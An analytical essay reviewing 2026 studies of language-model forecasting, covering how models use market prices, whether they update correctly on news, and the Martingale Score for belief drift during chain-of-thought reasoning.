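ForecastBench's documents support the scoring method but do not fully support the headline. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the benchmark measures a market question's difficulty by the market's Brier score. But as Dominus acknowledges, the scoring code uses the price on the day forecasts are due, not the older price in the prompt. On the 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer price scored 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry that copied the price in its prompt would therefore score about 0.0076 worse than the market in this test, and with enough questions it would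 count among the 442.

Some of the 527 entries also may not have seen a price. ForecastBench runs its own models both with and without it, Dominus describes excluding only reference and dummy entries, and outside teams don't publish their prompts. Dominus also compared the published leaderboard with the score for copying the older price, and 204 of 273 entries (75%) did no better than copying. This comparison uses the right price but doesn't account for luck.

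The better evidence of waste comes from ForecastBench, which asks its own models the same questions with and without the market price. I converted the results from the leaderboard's 0–100 index to Brier scores.

The typical run scored about 0.235 without the market price and 0.102 with it, where lower is better. Having the price helped the models a lot, but they would have done better still by submitting it unchanged, which would have scored 0.085.

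Some models repeat the market price they are given. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and that 26 of 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. A model that always copied the price would waste none of the price's information, because there would be no gap between forecast and price that could predict the model's errors, but it would add no information either.

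The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) gives a more favorable reading of the same leaderboard, comparing the models with superforecasters instead of prices. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the same test for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers a better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about one-off events.

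Both readings can be right, because the superforecasters' lead over the market was small and rested on 57 resolved questions, so a system could match them without clearly beating the price. A high p-value also doesn't establish equality, and the institute says only that the results fit parity better than outperformance. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also lists the age of the forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

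*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting-system developer Vaticinus Research, applies the reverse regression to 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It fits the outcomes first to the price alone and then to the price and a model's forecast together, using log-odds. It measures the improvement in log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Even a useless extra variable improves the fit by about 1/(2N) on N questions, so the preprint subtracts that amount. After this correction, the models' forecasts improved the fit by an average of 0.0012, with no upward trend from 2024 to 2026, compared with 0.091 for individual superforecasters' forecasts.

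The human figure is much less certain. The 1/(2N) correction is an approximation for large samples, but each superforecaster answered only about 28 market questions. The researchers confirmed the models' result on held-out questions in one round but had too few human answers to do the same for people. The models' average includes many plain models without search, so it doesn't rule out a larger contribution from the best systems.

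### Disagreeing with a price the model has not seen

Models generally do worse than the market when they forecast without seeing its price. On 208 Manifold questions in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), their Brier scores were 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's, even when the market price came from the date each model's training data ended. But a less accurate forecast can still contain information that the price lacks.

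Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, examined when this happens. They asked ten models about 150 Kalshi markets at five points in each market's life, with and without web search, and never gave them the price. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 came closest to the market overall, with a Brier score 6.8% higher (lower is better). Its score was 16.7% lower than the market's just after the markets opened and 83% higher just before they closed. Lee and colleagues suggest that early prices come from few traders, while late prices reflect much more information.

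They also examined 303 forecasts in which Claude differed from the price by more than 20 points. When the price was between 40% and 60%, Claude's forecast was closer than the price to the outcome in 80.9% of 68 cases. When the price was below 10% or above 90%, Claude's forecast was closer in only 19.8% of 81 cases.

The second figure looks worse for Claude than it is. If winning means being closer to the outcome, then at a price of 5% Claude can win only when the event happens. If prices are calibrated, that happens 5% of the time, and less than 10% of the time at any price in this group. Claude won about twice as often as that limit, so its disagreements may well have contained some information. Its Brier score in these cases was still much worse than the market's, which suggests that it moved too far from prices that needed only a small correction.

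If prices on the toss-up markets were calibrated, Claude would be expected to win at most about 60% of the time, so 80.9% is impressive. However, Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the 68 cases can include the same market at several dates. Leaked results could also explain the win rate, since a leak would lead Claude to disagree strongly and correctly with an uncertain market. The searches had a date filter, but such filters are imperfect. *AIA Forecaster* estimates that about 1.65% of its own search results revealed later information.

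### Combining a weaker model with a stronger forecast

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested whether such disagreements can improve a forecast. They collected 4,974 resolved questions that already had an outside forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Four open models from the gpt-oss and Llama families answered the questions without search or access to the outside forecast.

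The best model scored 0.0946 alone, far worse than the 0.0757 of the outside forecast after Platt scaling. Tiwari and colleagues combined the forecasts using weights learned only from questions that had already resolved. The weights differed by source, so the models could get more weight when combined with a Manifold price than with a Polymarket one. Sources with few resolved questions had weights close to those for all sources together. After a final recalibration, the combination scored 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement on the scaled outside forecast (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%).

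The models helped more where fewer people had contributed to the outside forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. The improvement was 0.0037 on Manifold but 0.0004 on Polymarket, where it could have been due to chance. This pattern may partly explain why the models in the Vaticinus preprint added little to prices, although that study tested models one at a time and pooled the sources.

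The evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues had set aside, the improvement was similar, at 0.0023, but its interval (−0.0004 to 0.0049) included zero. They also generated all the model forecasts after the events. They required each model's training data to end at least 31 days before the forecast date, which reduces the risk of leakage but can't eliminate it.

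In a side experiment, the same models did see the outside forecast. Their average Brier score improved from 0.1017 to 0.0979, and the correlation between their forecasts and the outside one rose from 0.60 to 0.84. But the maximum gain from combining the two forecasts fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Someone who plans to combine a model's forecast with a market price may therefore do better to hide the price from the model. The experiment also shows directly that the models waste information, because they saw the outside forecast and still scored far worse than it did.

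### Why matching the experts is not enough

Metaculus runs regular contests between forecasting bots and its own professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) has the latest results, from December 2026. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals beat every individual bot. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

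A tie in accuracy doesn't show that either side used its information well. In the town from the first section, the forecaster who sees the cloud but says only 60% or 40% has a Brier score of 0.20. Suppose another forecaster can't see the sky but has a crude barometer, whose readings justify forecasts of 72% and 28%. If she gives exactly those forecasts, she also scores about 0.20, because she makes full use of poor information while the first forecaster wastes good information.

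Two equally accurate forecasters can also make quite different errors. Averaging their forecasts then lowers the Brier score, just as averaging a model's repeated replies does. If a bot and a professional both score 0.10 but always differ by 20 percentage points, their average forecast scores 0.09. Each one's errors are then predictable from the other's forecast. The spring contest shows signs of such differences. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the questions but that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Such differences would not make the bots inefficient, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from them.

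Cassi's system had access to the market prices on ForecastBench. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe an earlier version that tied for second place behind the superforecasters. Its last step compared its forecast with the market price and, if the two were far apart, had a language model review and adjust the forecast. An otherwise similar Cassi entry without that step scored nearly 0.01 worse.

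## Do forecasts move enough when news arrives?

Comparing a model's forecast with a market price can show that the model failed to use information, but not whether it reacts too weakly or too strongly to news. To test that, a researcher needs the model's probabilities for the same question before and after the news, and a standard for how much the news should have changed them. The standard is hard to set because nobody can calculate, for example, how much a headline about peace talks should raise the probability of a ceasefire. Some researchers instead use the change in a human crowd's forecast.

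### The EvolveCast test

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, by Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, describes a test of this kind called EvolveCast, which uses 203 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, each with at least 100 human forecasts. The researchers treated a new comment on a question as a sign that something had happened. They searched for news from the week before the comment and kept the article most similar to the comment, which gave 1,613 pairs of questions and articles. They checked 20 pairs by hand and found 90% of the articles relevant.

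Each model gave two probabilities. The first prompt included the question's date and no news, and the second included the news item's date and headline. The researchers compared the change between the two answers with the change in the crowd's forecast over the same period. They tested six small open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Three were reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which write out their thinking before answering, and three were their ordinary counterparts.

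The test sorts every change into "up", "down" or "still". Picking one at random would match the crowd a third of the time. The best model's stated probabilities matched it 35% of the time, and the other five models' matched it 22% to 34% of the time. Token probabilities did no better. The models did better when asked only whether the headline should move the forecast up, down or not at all, with the best one matching the crowd 49% of the time.

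The researchers also tried giving the reasoning models more to work with. The table shows how often each model's change matched the crowd's.

| Reasoning model | One headline | All headlines so far | One headline and the crowd's forecast | Direction only, with the crowd's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 26% | 28% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 35% | 32% | 31% | 46% |
| 8 billion | 34% | 30% | 31% | 49% |

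Giving the two larger models every headline since the question opened made their forecasts slightly worse. Giving them the crowd's forecast didn't help either. That is odd, because GPT-4.5 repeated the prices in its ForecastBench prompts almost exactly. The failure to use the crowd's forecast may be specific to small models.

### Which way do the models miss?

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos conclude that models update too conservatively. They suggest that a short headline isn't enough to outweigh what a model learned from its training data. But most of their measures don't show whether models moved too little or too much. Their main measure of the size of updates is the average squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, which ranged from 0.023 to 0.027. If the crowd's forecast rises 20 points, a model whose forecast rises 5 points and one whose forecast rises 35 are both off by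 15 points, so they both score 0.0225.

The average squared distance between the models' forecasts and the crowd's also grew after the news, by 0.021 to 0.024. This would happen if the models' forecasts stayed the same while the crowd's changed, or if the models' forecasts changed at random.

Plotting the models' changes against the human ones would be more informative. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) does this for the shifts that an experimental treatment produced in ratings of news headlines. The shifts of GPT-5.2 and of Gemma, an open model, correlated about equally well with the human shifts (0.86 and 0.85). But GPT-5.2's shifts were close to human size and Gemma's were smaller, so only Gemma underreacted relative to people. These ratings weren't forecasts, but the same plot would show whether the models in EvolveCast move their forecasts more or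 less than people do.

The best available evidence is EvolveCast's breakdown of its models' mistakes. When the models gave only a direction, the two larger ones strongly favored "still", and this caution fits the researchers' conclusion. The smallest answered "up" too often. When the models gave probabilities, all three often confused "up" with "down". With all the headlines in the prompt instead of one, the two larger models also moved more often when the crowd had not. Extra headlines had the same effect in the direction-only task, where the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered "up" 278 times when the crowd was still, compared with 221 times after a single headline. A strong anchor in the training data doesn't explain why extra headlines caused more needless movement.

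The answer scale itself causes some of the "still" results, because it has only ten steps of about 10 percentage points each. Suppose a headline warrants a rise of 4 points and a model's belief rises by exactly 4. After rounding, the answer will stay the same about 60% of the time and jump by 10 points the other 40%. The average reaction is correct, but most of the results are recorded as "still". The crowd's forecast can move in much smaller steps, and a rise counts as "up" unless it is below the minimum the researchers set to exclude negligible changes. The researchers also gave replies in the wrong format the lowest possible score, so a formatting mistake could look like a large change in the model's forecast.

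### The crowd as a standard

The researchers used the crowd's forecast as the benchmark instead of the outcome because an outcome poorly indicates what a forecaster should have believed earlier. If the news justifies a probability of 60% and the event then happens, a model that forecast 100% will score better than one that forecast 60%, even though nobody could have been certain. A crowd's forecast can be 60%, and Metaculus forecasts have a good record of calibration.

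EvolveCast does not use the crowd's probability directly, however. It converts it with this formula:

h = σ( (ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2 ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

P is the probability that the crowd gave to the outcome that turned out to be correct. When P is 50%, the expression in brackets is 0 and h is 0.50. When P is 90%, the expression is 0.85 and h is 0.70. When P is 10%, it is −2.32 and h is 0.09. A 40-point rise in P from 50% therefore raises h by only 0.20, while a 40-point fall lowers it by about 0.41. The highest possible value of h is 0.73, which occurs when the crowd is certain of the correct answer.

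The formula isn't applied to the models' probabilities, so a model that copied the crowd exactly from 50% to 90% would seem to have moved twice as far as it should. Good crowds tend to move toward the correct answer, so the formula will often shrink the standard and make models look more reactive than they are. The researchers concluded that models underreact, and the formula can't have falsely produced that finding in those cases. But it does make the reported sizes of the underreaction hard to interpret.

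The formula may also reverse the direction of some of the crowd's movements. The model gives the probability of "yes", but P is the probability of the outcome that occurred. Suppose a question resolves "no" and the crowd had raised "yes" from 50% to 60%. P then falls from 50% to 40%, and h falls with it. A model that also raised its probability of "yes" would count as disagreeing with the crowd, unless the researchers converted h back into a probability of "yes". Their description of the formula does not include this step. The formula also makes the standard depend on the outcome, which the standard was meant to avoid.

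Even without the formula, the crowd and the model were responding to different information. The crowd's change reflects everything that happened between the question's opening and the news item, possibly over months, while the model saw one headline. A model that answers "still" may be right that the headline hardly matters. The prompts with all the headlines reduce this mismatch, but the forecasters could also read full articles and each other's comments. A model may also answer "still" because its training data included the outcome, in which case the headline shouldn't change its forecast. The makers of these models haven't disclosed when their training data end.

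The crowd may also react by the wrong amount. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) studied prices on Kalshi during live basketball games, where the score gives a good indication of what the price should be. Prices moved in the right direction after public news, but initially not far enough. Metaculus forecasts may have the same problem, because some forecasters will not have revisited a question since the news. If the news warrants a move of 10 points and the crowd moves 6, a model that also moves 6 will look perfect, while one that moves the full 10 will appear to overreact.

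### Testing revisions against outcomes

Scoring forecasts against outcomes avoids this problem, and the objection to doing so applies only to single questions. If the evidence justifies a forecast of 60% on each of 100 questions, about 60 of the events will happen. A forecaster who said 60% each time has an average error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24, while one who said 100% has an average error of −0.4 and a Brier score of 0.40.

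To test reactions, write p₁ for the probability before the news and p₂ for the one after it, and regress the final error on the revision:

Y − p₂ = a + g(p₂ − p₁) + error

A positive g means that after an upward revision, the event happens more often than the new probability implies, so the forecaster should have revised its forecast more. A negative g means that the forecaster revised its forecast too much. Economists run the same regression on forecasts of inflation and other series.

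In the rain example, both forecasters start from 50% the night before. The one who moves to 60% after seeing cloud has an average error of +20 points after a revision of +10, so g is 2. The one who moves to 95% has an average error of −15 points after a revision of +45, so g is −1/3. The warranted revision is (1 + g) times the actual one, which is 3 × 10 = 30 points for the first forecaster and 2/3 × 45 = 30 points for the second.

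A tester could run this regression on the EvolveCast data, since the outcomes are known, and could run it on the crowd's revisions as well to check whether the crowd is a suitable standard. The estimates would be imprecise, because there are only 203 questions and all the revisions of one question share its outcome. With one revision per question, revisions with a standard deviation of 15 points and errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% interval for g would extend about 0.37 either way. Such a test could easily miss a model that moved only three-quarters as far as it should. The crowd's forecast is much less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome, which is a better argument for using it as the standard than the one the researchers give.

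The regression can also be misleading when p₁ was a bad starting point or when replies vary at random. A random increase in p₂ raises the revision and lowers the error by the same amount, so random variation pushes g down and can make a model appear to overreact.

### Frontier models that follow the news

The EvolveCast models are very small by current standards. Two benchmarks from 2026 tracked much stronger models' forecasts as real news unfolded, but neither reports the regression above.

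Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, tested 12 models on 230 resolved Polymarket events. On several dates before each event resolved, a model could search a news archive up to that date and then make a forecast. Many events had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier scores sum the squared errors across all outcomes and range from 0 to 2. The models' average score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without access to news, it stayed near 0.769. From one forecast date to the next, scores improved by an average of 0.071 when the most new evidence had appeared and 0.007 when the least had, so the forecasts responded to news.

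The market improved much more over the same stages, from 0.597 to 0.438. The models seem to have underreacted, but they may have improved less because the archive lacked information that traders had. Ye and colleagues also discarded events whose prices had stayed flat and favored dates on which prices had moved, which may exaggerate the market's improvement.

In the main version of the test, the models started afresh on every date, without seeing their earlier forecasts. In another version, they carried over notes with their previous assessment, and their final scores were almost the same (0.612 against 0.606). Anchoring on earlier forecasts therefore explains little of the gap. Finding evidence may explain more. The models that noted down the most new evidence tended to improve the most (a rank correlation of 0.74), while the number of searches was more weakly correlated with improvement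 (0.31).

Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, found a larger loss of accuracy from updating step by step. Their agents (models that can use tools and act over many steps) went through a replay of January to March 2026, receiving new articles each day and updating their forecasts on 330 questions. By the end, GPT-5.5 gave the correct answer the highest probability on 24.8% of questions. When the researchers instead asked it each question separately, one day before the answer became known, it reached 31.2%. With no new articles, it reached 17.9%. So daily updating produced only about half of the improvement that the news made possible.

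Some of that shortfall is probably inattention rather than underreaction, since the agent couldn't react to articles it never opened. It had to choose which questions to revisit, and its 3,700 steps came to about 11 per question over three months. The *Forecast-Dojo* agents, which worked on one question at a time, lost almost nothing by carrying their earlier views forward.

A second experiment by Goel and colleagues better isolates the effect of the starting point. They gave five agents the same poor initial forecasts, taken from the weakest of the five, Qwen3.6 Plus. Three of the agents improved by similar amounts, but none of the five reached the score for making no forecast, although they were told that their forecasts were scoring below it. The stronger agents had beaten that score when they started from their own forecasts. The same agent with the same news scored differently depending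 on its initial forecasts, which is good evidence of too little adjustment, though inattention may again have contributed.

Forecasts can also move too much. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) describes models that gave too much weight to the latest headlines. In one case, a model correctly doubted that tariffs would rise, but switched to "yes" at 65% after reading reports that an increase to 150% was "likely". Goel and colleagues found that agents without memory sometimes followed weak search results toward an unsupported answer. These are selected examples, so they show that the error occurs but not how often.

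*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports the opposite tendency. The models it tested had news and market data, and on markets that resolved "yes" they often gave lower probabilities than the market did, especially when the market was almost certain. But looking only at events that happened makes any cautious forecaster look too cautious, because it leaves out the events where caution made the forecast more accurate. The comparison also measures the level of the forecasts, not how far a particular piece of news moved them.

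### Training against unsupported changes

If models revise their forecasts for bad reasons, one remedy is to train them not to. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 by rewarding good reasoning instead of correct forecasts. The model researches a question in stages. At the end of a stage, it writes down its current probabilities, its evidence and what to look up next, and the software then deletes the raw search results.

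A second model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage on 15 criteria without access to the outcome. One criterion is whether the size and direction of a change in probability are proportional to the new evidence. An unsupported change scores 0 and a well-supported one scores 2. An unchanged forecast can also score 2 if there is no relevant new evidence. All 15 criteria count equally, so an unsupported change can lower the reward by at most 1/15 of its maximum. Inventing a fact brings a much larger penalty, because it replaces the whole reward with −1.

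The trained system forecast well. On 126 Polymarket questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.221. Writing summaries between stages lowered it to 0.193 without any training, and imitating good examples lowered it to 0.162. Reinforcement learning with the graded reward then brought it to 0.147 with the PPO algorithm and 0.160 with GRPO. The market scored 0.134. On 229 ForecastBench questions, reinforcement learning improved the score from 0.192 to 0.151 with PPO and 0.176 with GRPO.

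None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the penalty for unsupported changes, because every version of the reward also included the other 14 points. The effect of the whole reward also depended on the setup. Without the staged summaries, the model trained with PPO did worse than the untrained model on the Polymarket questions.

Chai and colleagues also tracked the probabilities from the first summary to the last. With PPO, the Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160 on ForecastBench and from 0.177 to 0.147 on Polymarket. With GRPO, average confidence on ForecastBench rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while the Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183, so the penalty didn't prevent all unjustified gains in confidence.

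Some revisions were large and sensible. The PPO model initially gave a 98% chance that Airbnb's stock would reach $188 that week because it had found a reported high of $189.33. It then identified that only stock prices after the prediction market's creation counted, and it looked up a prediction-market price that favored "no". It cut its forecast to 58% and eventually 45%, and the answer was "no". Because the model could look up such prices, better scores may partly reflect better use of other people's forecasts.

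The reward also depends on how much movement the grader, GLM-5.2, scores highly. If it favors forecasts that move too little on strong evidence, training will teach the forecaster to underreact, and the grades won't reveal the problem. Chai and colleagues justify ignoring outcomes by showing that, in 150 attempts at 30 questions, forecasts with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. They take this to mean that outcomes can't expose bad reasoning. With so few questions, it could equally mean that the test was too small to detect a difference, or that some of the supposed errors did little harm. Regressing the final errors on the revisions, before and after training, would show whether the model had learned to move by the right amount or only by an amount that the grader scores highly.

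## Can a model's revisions be predicted while it reasons?

A model's forecast can change without new information. Most current models write out a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before answering, and this reasoning may lean toward "yes" at the start and "no" at the end. He et al. tested whether the direction of such changes is predictable. Their test doesn't require known outcomes, so it also works on questions that never resolve, such as whether a moral claim is right.

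### The Martingale Score

Write p₁ for the probability before a step of reasoning and p₂ for the probability after it. The test regresses the change on the starting point:

p₂ − p₁ = a + M p₁ + error

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It equals the covariance of the change with p₁, divided by the variance of p₁.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on four questions, and one step later it is at 17%, 39%, 61% and 83%. The changes are −3, −1, +1 and +3 points. The change rises by 2 points for every 20-point increase in the starting probability, so M is 2/20 = 0.1. Every probability moved further from 50%, a pattern He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. If the probabilities had moved toward 50% by the same amounts, M would be −0.1.

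A rational reasoner scores zero because, by the martingale property, the average change is zero at every value of p₁. The average of p₁ times the change is therefore also zero, and so is the covariance.

Revisions can be perfectly predictable even when M is zero. For example, if every probability rises by 5 points whatever its starting value, the rise appears only in the intercept a. A positive M also doesn't always mean movement away from 50%. The line predicts no change at p₁ = −a/M. If that point is 30%, a model with M = 0.1 will tend to move from 40% to 41%, toward 50%.

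### Six models and three kinds of question

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. They used forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions posted on r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views), and questions about whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

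Each model either reasoned alone through chain of thought or debated a copy of itself. It received no special instruction, an instruction to be critical of its prior opinion, or a "prior-conforming" instruction to argue only for its existing belief. There were 54 chain-of-thought setups and 54 debate setups. GPT-4o then acted as the judge and assigned a number to the belief at each step.

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. Averaging the six models gives these scores per step:

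| Domain | No instruction | Critical | Prior-conforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.100 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| Paper review | 0.086 | 0.087 | −0.002 |

The effect per step is small but can accumulate. DeepSeek V3, used as a second judge, recorded about 6.5 beliefs per problem, which implies five or six steps. Over five steps, a score of 0.1 multiplies a belief's distance from the unchanged point by 1.1⁵, or about 1.6. If that point is 50%, a belief that starts at 60% ends at 66%. With the forecasting average of 0.037, it ends at 62%.

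He et al. report averages of 0.037 for forecasting, 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView and 0.086 for paper review. The paper review average matches their individual results only if you ignore the minus signs; with the signs, it is 0.057.

All three negative scores came from paper review under the prior-conforming instruction, which should have produced the most entrenchment. One possible explanation is that one-sided arguments pushed nearly every belief to a similar probability. If all the beliefs end near 90%, for example, those that started lowest rise the most, which makes the slope negative. A model's reasoning can therefore be entirely one-sided and still produce a low Martingale Score.

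The debate results are less clear. None of the 18 forecasting scores differed significantly from zero, and 12 were negative. But these estimates were imprecise, since a debate score of −0.093 was not significant while a chain-of-thought score of 0.012 was. He et al. conclude from a pooled regression that debate reduces entrenchment. In paper review, however, the debate scores averaged 0.143, well above the chain-of-thought scores. A debate turn may contain more argument than a single step of reasoning, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

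Regressing a change on its starting value is a well-known source of spurious results. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) gave seven models increasingly detailed briefings on 40 Manifold questions. Models that started with a higher average probability on the correct outcome gained less from the briefings (a correlation of −0.55), partly because a probability close to 100% has little room to rise. This limit and random measurement noise both push the slope down, so neither is likely to explain He and colleagues' positive scores.

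Jenkins and Cardei also applied a traditional remedy, Oldham's method, which correlates the change with the average of the starting and final values. It reduced their correlation to −0.02, but it would not work as a test of the martingale property. Suppose a rain forecaster starts at 50% and properly moves to either 80% or 20%. The move to 80% is a change of +30 points with an average of 65%, and the move to 20% is a change of −30 points with an average of 35%. Oldham's method would find a strong positive relationship and make this forecaster look entrenched.

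### What the judge measured

He and colleagues say they measure the belief a model expresses in its text. But they ask the judge, GPT-4o, for its own probability that the answer is "yes", as "an independent third-party observer", after reading each step. The first step is blank, so GPT-4o gives its first probability before reading any of the reasoning. When DeepSeek R1 is tested, the first "prior" is therefore GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o tends to move too little from its first estimate, that bias will count against R1.

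The judge also saw all the steps at once and rated them in a single reply. The prompt included an instruction to base each rating only on the current and earlier steps, but the judge had already read the ending. A judge that has read a final "yes" might give ratings such as 55%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and one that has read a final "no" might give 45%, 40%, 30% and 20%. Together, those series have a strongly positive slope. Rating each step in a separate call, with the later steps hidden, would remove this problem.

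To check GPT-4o's ratings, He and colleagues compared them with those of three other models and two people. The correlations were 0.75 to 0.78 for the models, and 0.88 and 0.72 for the people, who rated only 20 and 18 problems. The raters therefore broadly agreed on how likely "yes" was, but these correlations don't show whether they agreed on the small changes between steps, which the Martingale Score uses. Two raters could both put one belief near 80% and another near 30% while disagreeing about which way each had just moved.

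Even a perfect reader of a chain of thought might record changes in belief that never took place in the model. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compared what a monitor could infer from the text with the output of a probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations) and with the answer the model gave when forced to stop reasoning. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answer both revealed the final answer from the beginning, long before the monitor could identify it. On harder questions, the reasoning did add information.

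Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar for decisions about whether to use a tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When the researchers changed the decision by altering the model's activations, the reasoning often justified the new choice. If a model has already settled on an answer but its reasoning builds up to it gradually, a judge may record growing confidence when only the presentation is changing.

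### Entrenchment or a timid first answer?

Even if the model's beliefs are measured accurately, a positive Martingale Score has two possible explanations. The reasoning may make the model more confident in its first answer without justification, or the first probability may have been too close to 50% and the reasoning may have corrected it. The score can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't use outcomes.

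Take a model that starts at 60% on half of its questions and 40% on the other half, and that ends its reasoning at 70% and 30%. The changes are +10 and −10 points, so M is 20/20 = 1 for the whole chain, an enormous score. What this says about the reasoning depends on how often the events happen:

| Events happen after a first answer of 60% / 40% | Brier score at start | Brier score at end | Fault |
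|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 0.22 | 0.21 | first answer too timid |
| 60% / 40% | 0.24 | 0.25 | reasoning adds false confidence |

The model violates the martingale property in both cases. In the first, its initial estimate should have been 70%, and users who let it finish reasoning get the right probability. In the second, users would do better to stop it early.

The regression of final errors on revisions, introduced for news, separates the two cases. In the first case, the final errors average zero after both upward and downward revisions, so the slope g is 0. In the second, the final forecasts are on average 10 points too high after a revision of +10 and 10 points too low after a revision of −10, so g is −1. A tester could also calculate the Mincer-Zarnowitz slope for both the first and the last probabilities. A fall from 2 to 1 means the reasoning has corrected underconfident forecasts,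 while a fall from 1 to 0.5 means it has made calibrated forecasts overconfident.

He et al. had the outcomes of their forecasting questions but did not report either regression. They found that reasoning had a slight tendency to bring beliefs closer to the outcome, except under the prior-conforming instruction. This does not clearly support the more favorable explanation, because they measured the absolute distance between the belief and the outcome, which overconfidence can reduce. If an event has a 60% chance, raising the forecast from 60% to 100% reduces the average distance from 0.48 to 0.40 but worsens the Brier score.

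Chai and colleagues compared Brier scores at the start and end of their agents' research. Both trained models became more confident on all three benchmarks. A rational forecaster also becomes more confident on average as it learns, so this alone isn't a fault. On the Polymarket questions, confidence rose by only 1.6 points and Brier scores clearly improved. The GRPO model's confidence rose more on ForecastBench, but its Brier score got slightly worse.

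The agents were also finding new evidence, so these results don't test reasoning alone. In one case, the GRPO model initially gave a 4% chance that a character would say "leprechaun" in a television episode. After learning that a central character was half leprechaun and consulting a market price, it raised its forecast to 95%, and a character did say the word.

### Does entrenchment cause inaccuracy?

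He and colleagues support the less favorable explanation mainly by showing that setups with higher Martingale Scores also had worse Brier scores. For forecasting with chain of thought, their fitted line gives a Brier score slightly better than a constant 50% forecast's (0.25) at a Martingale Score of zero, and worse than that forecast's at a Martingale Score of 0.04. The association remained when they controlled for domain, model, prompt and reasoning method, but they acknowledge that they did not demonstrate it within paper review.

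They write that they demonstrated "the *causality* of belief entrenchment and accuracy", which goes beyond this evidence. The experiment varied the instructions, so it can show how an instruction affects the Martingale Score and accuracy, but not that the first effect causes the second. The prior-conforming instruction forbade any mention of the opposing view, which could easily make a forecast worse by leaving out relevant considerations, even if the beliefs did not drift at all.

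The drift is also probably too small to be the main cause of the poor forecasts. Suppose the first answers are calibrated and have a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions that resolve "yes" half the time. Their Brier score would be 0.21. Five steps with a Martingale Score of 0.04 would move the answers about 1.22 times as far from 50%, which adds (0.22)² × 0.04, or about 0.002, to the Brier score. The result, about 0.212, is still much better than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering 50%. Forecasts as poor as the ones in the study must have had some other serious problem, probably first answers that were already overconfident or poorly informed, which could produce both a bad Brier score and a high Martingale Score.

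Another weakness is that He and colleagues used the absolute value of the Martingale Score. This treats scores of −0.09 and +0.09 as equally bad, although only the positive score indicates entrenchment. In the forecasting debates, where no score differed significantly from zero, the absolute value may mostly have measured noise.

A better experiment would change only the drift. A tester could take the probabilities from finished chains of thought, undo the average stretching, and check whether the Brier score improves on new questions. If it doesn't, the drift was harmless or even useful.

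### Thinking without new evidence

He and colleagues define entrenchment as updating in favor of existing opinions rather than in response to new evidence. But their chain-of-thought models received no new evidence. They had no search tool, and in paper review they had all the reviews from the start. It isn't obvious that the martingale property applies to a model that reasons without new evidence.

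Real reasoners need time to work out what their evidence implies, so they can sensibly revise a probability without new evidence. For example, roughly 22% of odd numbers near 10,000 are prime. Before testing such a number, someone can sensibly give it a 22% chance of being prime, then try some divisions and arrive at 0% or 100%. These revisions average zero, because a 22% chance of rising 78 points balances a 78% chance of falling 22 points (0.22 × 78 − 0.78 × 22 = 0). A textbook Bayesian works out every consequence of its evidence instantly, so its probabilities never change without new evidence. That standard is too strict for any real reasoner, because it counts every revision during reasoning as a mistake, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

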